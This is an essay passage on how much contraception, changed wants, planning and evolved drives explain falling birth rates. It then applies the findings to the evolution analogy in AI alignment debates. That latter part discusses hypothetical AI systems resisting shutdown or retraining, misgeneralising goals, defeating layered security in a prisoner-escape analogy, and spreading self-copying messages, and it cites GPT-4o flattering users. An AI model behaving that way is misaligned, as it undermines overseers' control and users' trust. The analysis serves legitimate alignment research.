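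Averaging over the possible orders gives the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. It treats both causes alike, and the shares add up to the total. It is a reasonable convention, but because it is a convention, the 2.25 it gives is not a fact about why births fell.

Bongaarts's formula has the same problem when we count in births instead of logarithms. The total gap between Niger and Colombia is 5.4 births per woman. If Niger's contraception index changed to Colombia's and nothing else did, births per woman would fall by 4.4. If everything else changed first, the same change in contraception would reduce them by only 2.9.

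In the strictest version of Coale's theory, births can't fall much unless all three conditions hold, so whichever condition arrives last appears to cause the whole decline. If Blanc is right, French couples already had reasons to want fewer children when the Church lost influence, and births fell once birth control became acceptable. We would then naturally credit the change in religion. South Koreans had contraception by 1990, so we naturally credit whatever changed afterwards. But the earlier conditions were just as necessary in both countries.

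Experiments have this problem too, because they measure the effect of one cause under the conditions that exist where the experiment is run. Free contraceptives might reduce births much more in Burkina Faso once parents have pensions and want three children, but we can't estimate how much more from the trial.

### Ranges for the three questions

Deliberate birth control probably accounts for between half (Cambodia) and four-fifths (Colombia) of the gap between very high and low birth rates in recent decades, though a larger set of countries would presumably give a wider range. The share was probably even higher in France, because marriage contributed little to the decline there. It may be lower in South Korea and the United States today, where fewer people are forming couples.

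New contraceptive technology accounts for almost none of the European decline before 1900. For later declines in poorer countries, the best evidence comes from programmes that supplied contraceptives. Profamilia reduced lifetime births by about a third of a child per woman. Cavalcanti and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.78 of a child for Matlab, but that includes the effects of home visits and health care. These reductions are about 8 and 20 per cent of a fall from six births to two. Lant Pritchett similarly attributed 5 to 10 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries to family planning programmes or lack of access, according to Karra and Wilde.

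A range of 5 to 20 per cent is therefore reasonable for the effect of better access in poorer countries, although some programmes had no detectable effect. Hannusch and Yum report that supplying modern contraceptives in these countries often increases their use but often has only a modest or insignificant effect on births. The pill may have caused up to 40 per cent of the American decline around 1960, but part of that was births being postponed. None of these figures measures what would happen if all modern contraceptives disappeared. Romania came closest to that situation, and completed families there grew by at most about 25 per cent.

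The literature does not support any percentage for how much of the decline changed wants and costs explain. They probably mattered more than new technology in most of the long declines, though Matlab may be an exception. Some individual causes have estimated effects, such as a reduction of half a child for the French inheritance law and 1 to 1.3 children for pensions in Namibia and Brazil. Adding these estimates up would be a mistake because they come from different countries and the effects may depend on each other.

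The number of children people want is also hard to separate from the constraints they face. Karra and Wilde define preferences as how a person would rank the options without constraints, and demand as what the person would choose given real ones. A woman who would prefer four children but can afford only two may tell an interviewer that she wants two. If housing became cheaper, she might say three, even though her preferences had not changed.

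Researchers give very different figures for the importance of desired fertility. Pritchett found that it accounts for about 90 per cent of the differences in fertility between countries. Ibitoye, Casterline and Zhang concluded in 2022 that changes in fertility preferences explain less than 10 per cent of the increase in modern contraceptive use in poorer countries, according to N-IUSSP's *Fertility transitions in the Global South*. These findings don't contradict each other, because the first is about births and the second is about contraceptive use.

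Suppose that 60 per cent of women want to avoid a pregnancy and 30 per cent of those women use contraception, so 18 per cent of all women do both. Later, 65 per cent want to avoid a pregnancy and 70 per cent of those women use contraception, so the share doing both rises to 45.5 per cent. Nearly all of the increase comes from women becoming more likely to act on what they want. But they may do so because a pill is now available, because their neighbours no longer disapprove, or because having another child would now mean losing a good job. Researchers could not distinguish these reasons by asking women only whether they want to avoid a pregnancy.

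There is also no defensible estimate of how much of the decline explicit planning explains, because no study has measured how many of the couples who avoided births both had an aim and compared ways to reach it. Couples probably planned whether to have a baby soon much more often than they planned a total. The French twins and the English interviews suggest that many couples had no target number even as families were getting smaller, and American families began to cluster at two children only later.

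Nobody has estimated how much of the decline evolved drives explain. Their share would be hard to separate from that of planning, because a drive can be the reason for a plan. For example, some South Korean parents seem to stop at one child because they want status.

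## What the answer means for the argument from evolution to AI

Alignment researchers who bring up evolution usually use the condom as their example. In *A central AI alignment problem*, Nate Soares points out that apes eat because they are hungry and have sex because it feels good. They can't reason about genetic fitness, so they could hardly pursue it on purpose. Humans can reason about it, but instead of starting to eat and have sex for its sake, "they invent condoms".

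Soares expects something similar from AI. He thinks that once a system can cope with situations far from its training, its abilities will carry over but its good behaviour will not. He argues that accurate thinking helps with many different tasks, so training on almost any of them builds general competence, but nothing comparable pushes a system's goals towards what its developers wanted. For example, a team might train a system to let certain characters in a video game switch it off, find that this works, and later discover that a more capable version resists being switched off.

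### Knowing about fitness

The claim that people who understand genetic fitness do not adopt it as a goal hardly depends on birth statistics. A man who wanted as many genetic descendants as possible could drop most of his other activities and donate sperm. The blogger dynomight, in *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, mentions a Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children, but very few men try this. If women everywhere still had six children each, they would presumably do so out of love or for support in old age, and Soares would still be right about their goals. The fall in birth rates shows how much the mismatch between people's goals and genetic fitness can affect the number of children they have.

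It is less clear that the mismatch began to matter because people became more capable. When French couples started having fewer children around 1760, they used an ancient method of contraception and were no cleverer than their great-grandparents. They can't have considered fitness and rejected it, because Mendel's work on heredity came a century later and biologists didn't define inclusive fitness until a century after that.

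Soares could reply that a species' capabilities include everything its societies have learned and built. But then birth rates should have fallen first in England, which was richer and more literate than France. People needed some ability to plan before they could limit births, but they seem to have had that ability for a very long time before most of them used it to do so.

### Planning as a source and as a means

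To work out what went wrong, dynomight separates two steps. Selection gave people simpler goals that used to lead to reproduction, and people pursue those goals with varying success. Using a list of seven goals that psychologists published in 2010, dynomight scores modern people out of ten on how strongly they still pursue each one. Status gets 10, avoiding hunger and cold 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship 6. The average across all seven is 8.2.

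Dynomight says the scores are invented, but it is hard to dispute that people still care a great deal about most of these things. The failure seems to lie in the first step, because none of the goals would lead anyone to a sperm bank. Dynomight attributes this failure largely to intelligence, because we "can think and plan" and so are better at getting what a drive rewards without the result that used to come with it.

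Planning could contribute to this in two ways. It could produce a new goal, as when somebody thinks hard about ethics and concludes that having children is wrong. Or it could be a means to something the person already wanted, such as sex without a baby or a child who does well at school.

Most of the family planning in the demographic record looks like a means to other goals. French farmers who had fewer children after the inheritance law of 1793 probably wanted to keep the farm in one piece, and there is no reason to think that wish was new. South Korean parents who stop at one child so they can pay for tutors want that child to get ahead. Some goals have changed too, since young American women now seem less likely to want children than earlier generations were. But people may have picked up such changes from friends, campaigns or television, and it is hard to tell from a survey whether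 a goal is new or an old one has become too expensive.

If planning were mainly a source of new goals, AI developers would have to worry that a system with good goals might reason its way to different ones. If planning is mainly a means of pursuing existing goals, a system may have the wrong goal from the start and do little harm until it finds a better way to pursue it. Good behaviour in a weak system would then be poor evidence of how a strong one would behave, which is close to what Soares fears. The historical record on births fits the second possibility better, although it can't show that AI systems will be like people in this way.

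### Divergence without search

A system may not even need to plan to do serious harm. In 2020 Matthew Barnett argued that humans, though the standard example of a mesa-optimizer, do not fit the strict definition, which requires an internal search and an explicit objective. He thought people usually consider three or four options at most, after habits and rules of thumb have narrowed the choice, and he doubted that the brain contains an explicit objective. He was more concerned about "malign generalization", in which a system stays competent in new conditions but does something so harmful that total failure would have been better.

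His example is a program that lands a spacecraft on the Moon. The real landing pad is the patch of ground between two flags, but in training it is also always red. The program learns three rules:

- If the red ground is to the left, run the left thruster at 45 per cent and the right at 50.
- If it is to the right, run the left thruster at 50 per cent and the right at 45.
- If it is directly below, run both at 35 per cent.

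If the real pad is blue and there is a red crater nearby, the program will steer competently into the crater. It never compares or scores plans. Barnett argued that a far more capable system could have the same structure, with simple rules determining which of many complicated routines to run. One routine might search for the fastest route to Paris, but the mistake could still be in the rules that set Paris as the destination.

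Hubinger replied that such a system still has an objective, which switches between cases. He suspected that a system would need search to be capable enough to pose a serious risk, though he was unsure. Another reply was that the most dangerous things people do clearly involve planning. The September 11 attackers, for example, must have compared ways to carry out their attack.

A third reply imagines three prisoners. Alice thinks about nothing but escape. Carol would walk out if she came across an open door, but makes no plans. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour working on how to get out. Suppose the prison has five layers of security, each of which fails one time in ten. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail together is

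0.1<sup>5</sup> = 0.00001

or one in 100,000, so Carol will almost certainly stay inside. Bob will look for a way to make all five fail at once. He may take longer than Alice to find one, but the prison has nearly as much to fear from him, even though he spends most of his day like Carol.

The English couples whom Kate Fisher interviewed planned a little, mostly about the next baby, and ended up with a third as many children as their grandparents. An AI system could likewise end up far from what its developers wanted without having a long-term goal or a secret plan, so a developer who looked only for elaborate plans might miss the problem.

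However, a small family is the result of many small efforts, and a couple who are careful on most nights get most of the benefit. Bob, by contrast, gets nothing unless he defeats all five layers of security. Falling birth rates are good evidence that short-range planning can add up to a large change, but they provide very little evidence about whether it is enough for a feat in which every step has to work.

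No human example exactly matches Barnett's case, in which nobody searches at all. The closest may be young Americans since 2008, who see less of their friends and form fewer couples. If that lowered births, it did so without anybody planning a smaller family. But these young people still chose how to spend their evenings, and most of those with partners deliberately used contraception.

### Old drives in new conditions

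Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI, doubts that humans have departed very far from what selection favoured. He argues that selection favours particular traits in particular conditions rather than having a single target. Among moths in English cities, it favoured dark wings when soot was heavy and pale wings once the air was cleaner. Fitness is just a measure of how strongly selection favours a trait. People inherited many desires, including those for sex, children and status, and they weigh these differently as circumstances change.

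Sotala thinks people today mostly still do what they evolved to do. In a 2022 poll, only 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any. He also doubts that contraception broke an old link between sex and surviving children, because parents could always neglect or kill a baby they did not want. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, tend to have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Modern people may have small families because they live more like foragers than farmers. Sotala infers that an AI trained to care about one thing might keep caring about it even more reliably than people care about children.

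The speed of the decline in Iran supports part of this, since the same drives must have produced both large and small families. But the poll counts a parent of one child the same as a parent of six, so it would not show a fall from five children to two. Infanticide is also a poor substitute for contraception, because the mother has already been through a dangerous pregnancy. At least one group of foragers, the !Kung, did not choose their small families.

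The Uppsala records are a bigger problem for Sotala's view. If people's inherited way of weighing children against other things still served fitness, couples with small families should have left about as many descendants as couples with large ones, but they left far fewer. People's drives can therefore persist after they stop producing the result that made selection favour them. A developer who cares about the result can't take much comfort from an AI system that has kept its old drives.

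If birth rates fell mainly because conditions changed, the lesson for AI is mainly about testing. The landing program would probably have learned the right rule if its designers had varied the colour of the pad. Similarly, somebody who studied parents only in places without pensions might conclude that they wanted six children for their own sake. Births fell when Namibia and Brazil expanded pensions, so those parents had wanted children partly for security. Developers can learn more about what a system is pursuing by watching it in many different conditions.

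Testing an AI system only helps with conditions that developers think to include. People created most of the conditions that lowered their birth rates, including cities, long schooling and pensions. An AI system that could change its surroundings might also create situations that nobody had tested it in.

### Status as a success

The drive for social status seems to have survived the move to modern life especially well. Eli Tyre notes in *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* that people recognise and pursue status whether it comes from money, technical skill or military success. They plan careers over decades to gain it, in professions that did not exist when humans evolved.

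After criticism, Tyre called the post badly written and narrowed its claim. The narrower claim is that selection can apparently produce a lasting desire for something abstract, such as status, which people seek even on internet forums where they never see each other's faces. Some people had argued that evolution could never have made humans want something as abstract as genetic fitness, only things close to the senses, such as sugar or a pretty face. Tyre does not claim that this makes alignment easy.

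The main objection is that "status" may just be our name for whatever people turned out to pursue, in which case it isn't surprising that they pursue it so well. Nobody has defined status independently of what people want and precisely enough to check whether they are aiming at it. This weakens the claim that selection hit a target, but people still make long plans to gain prestige.

In South Korea, that pursuit may be one reason birth rates are low. If so, one of the drives that adapted best to modern life is also reducing people's genetic fitness. Developers would need a system to keep pursuing the same goal in new conditions, and they would also need that goal to keep leading to what they wanted.

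### Whether humans are a failure at all

Eight billion people might seem an odd example of reproductive failure. *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* argues that humans have done more than 10,000 times as well as a typical species of great ape. If intelligence tended to ruin reproduction, we might expect to find the remains of other clever species that had stopped having young, and there are none. (As the essay concedes, we could only be having this discussion in a species that survived.)

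Critics of the essay reply that selection favours genes that become more common than their rivals, not large populations. Suppose a gene helps its carriers have slightly more young than non-carriers, but makes every member of the species have slightly fewer than before. The gene will spread, even if the species eventually dies out.

People with small families are doing badly by this relative standard, as the Uppsala records show. But humans have done extremely well so far in total numbers, largely because deaths fell before births did. Total numbers are arguably closer to what an AI developer cares about, which is whether things turn out well overall. This success may not last, since at South Korea's recent rate of 0.8 births per woman, each generation would be about 38 per cent as large as the one before (0.8/2.1).

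*The Evolution Argument Sucks*, from early 2026, goes further and suggests that a stronger desire for children might have left fewer humans alive today, because people would have spent less effort on what led to industry. This is possible, but nobody knows how to test it. Even if it is true of the past, it does not explain why people who already live in industrial societies have so few children.

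### How training differs from evolution

Five years after his lunar lander example, Barnett and two colleagues at the AI company Mechanize attacked the comparison with evolution in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), a response to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds far less information than a brain and nothing that a person learns in life. Gradient descent, the usual method for training neural networks, adjusts every parameter in the network directly.

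Evolution is therefore more like designing a learning procedure and leaving it to train the network, so it would be unsurprising if the finished network had unexpected goals. Barnett and colleagues think gradient descent is closer to the way a person learns. They conclude, "You do get what you train for," because a child who grows up where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too.

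S.K., in *Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, replies that this fails for extramarital sex, which plenty of people have despite growing up among people who condemn it. S.K. also gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which learned to flatter users because they rewarded flattery, although OpenAI's own rules forbade it. In one sense OpenAI got exactly the behavior it trained for, even though it didn't want that behavior.

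Birth records offer a rough test of how far upbringing determines what people do, since parents who had many children may never have told their children to do the same. People whose parents had moved from devout French districts, or had immigrated to the United States from countries with high birth rates, had somewhat more children than their neighbours. But in Uppsala, growing up in a very large family made no difference to how many children people had. Upbringing had some influence, but people dropped much of what they had grown up with when their circumstances changed.

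*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, also from early 2026, compares AI training to dog breeding. Breeders choose which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as developers choose training data and rewards. In most breeds, this has produced dogs that rarely attack people. The essay argues that gradient descent should work better than breeding, because breeders have to wait for useful mutations and can't put a complicated idea into a dog's genome. Language models can already represent ideas such as human welfare, though the essay accepts that representing an idea is different from caring about it.

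Developers have far more control than natural selection had, so these criticisms considerably weaken any prediction that AI will go wrong *because* humans did. But the risk remains. Breeders also produced pugs that struggle to breathe, because they selected for flat faces and paid too little attention to the airways. The essay also admits that a superintelligent dog might prefer a world of ideal owners to one that suited actual humans.

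### One species and nine generations

In *The Standard Analogy*, a dialogue about these arguments, the pessimist defends the comparison between evolution and AI on the grounds that evolution is the only known optimization process to have produced a general intelligence. That is a reason to study it, but we can't learn from one case how often such processes go wrong. Even if they failed only one time in twenty, the one case we can observe would have a one in twenty chance of being a failure. Birth rates from more countries don't help, because people everywhere belong to the same species and so count as one case.

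The human case can serve as an existence proof that a process selecting for one thing can produce a system that pursues another. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* accepts that much but argues that nothing stronger follows, partly because a genome may be unable to specify an abstract goal that every adult will hold whatever their upbringing. Developers do not face that obstacle, because they train the network itself.

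Culture makes the human case harder to interpret. French priests probably kept birth rates up for a while, and contact with French speakers may later have helped to lower them elsewhere. dynomight thinks birth rates would be even lower if parents did not raise their children to value having children, and worries about what would happen if AI systems learned from each other in a similar way. The messages that spread best might be ones that encourage systems to copy themselves, whatever their developers had trained them to do. The birth record doesn't show how likely that is, but it does show that ideas can change behaviour much faster than genes can.

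Selection has also had little time to respond. France has had low or falling birth rates for about nine generations, and most countries for far fewer. A developer can retrain a system within weeks, which is a large advantage over evolution. But this works only if the developer notices the problem and the system does not resist retraining, and Soares expects a sufficiently capable system to resist.

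Tests on existing AI models are a much better guide to similar systems than the comparison with evolution is. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* likens reasoning from evolution to estimating one war's casualties from the average of all wars when reports from the battlefield are available. *Sharp left turn discourse* (2025) objects that the dispute is about systems that keep learning and changing their own ideas and options, and that tests on models without this ability can't settle it. For systems that differ from existing models as much as this objection supposes, both kinds of evidence are weak, and the history of human birth rates can't supply the missing probability.
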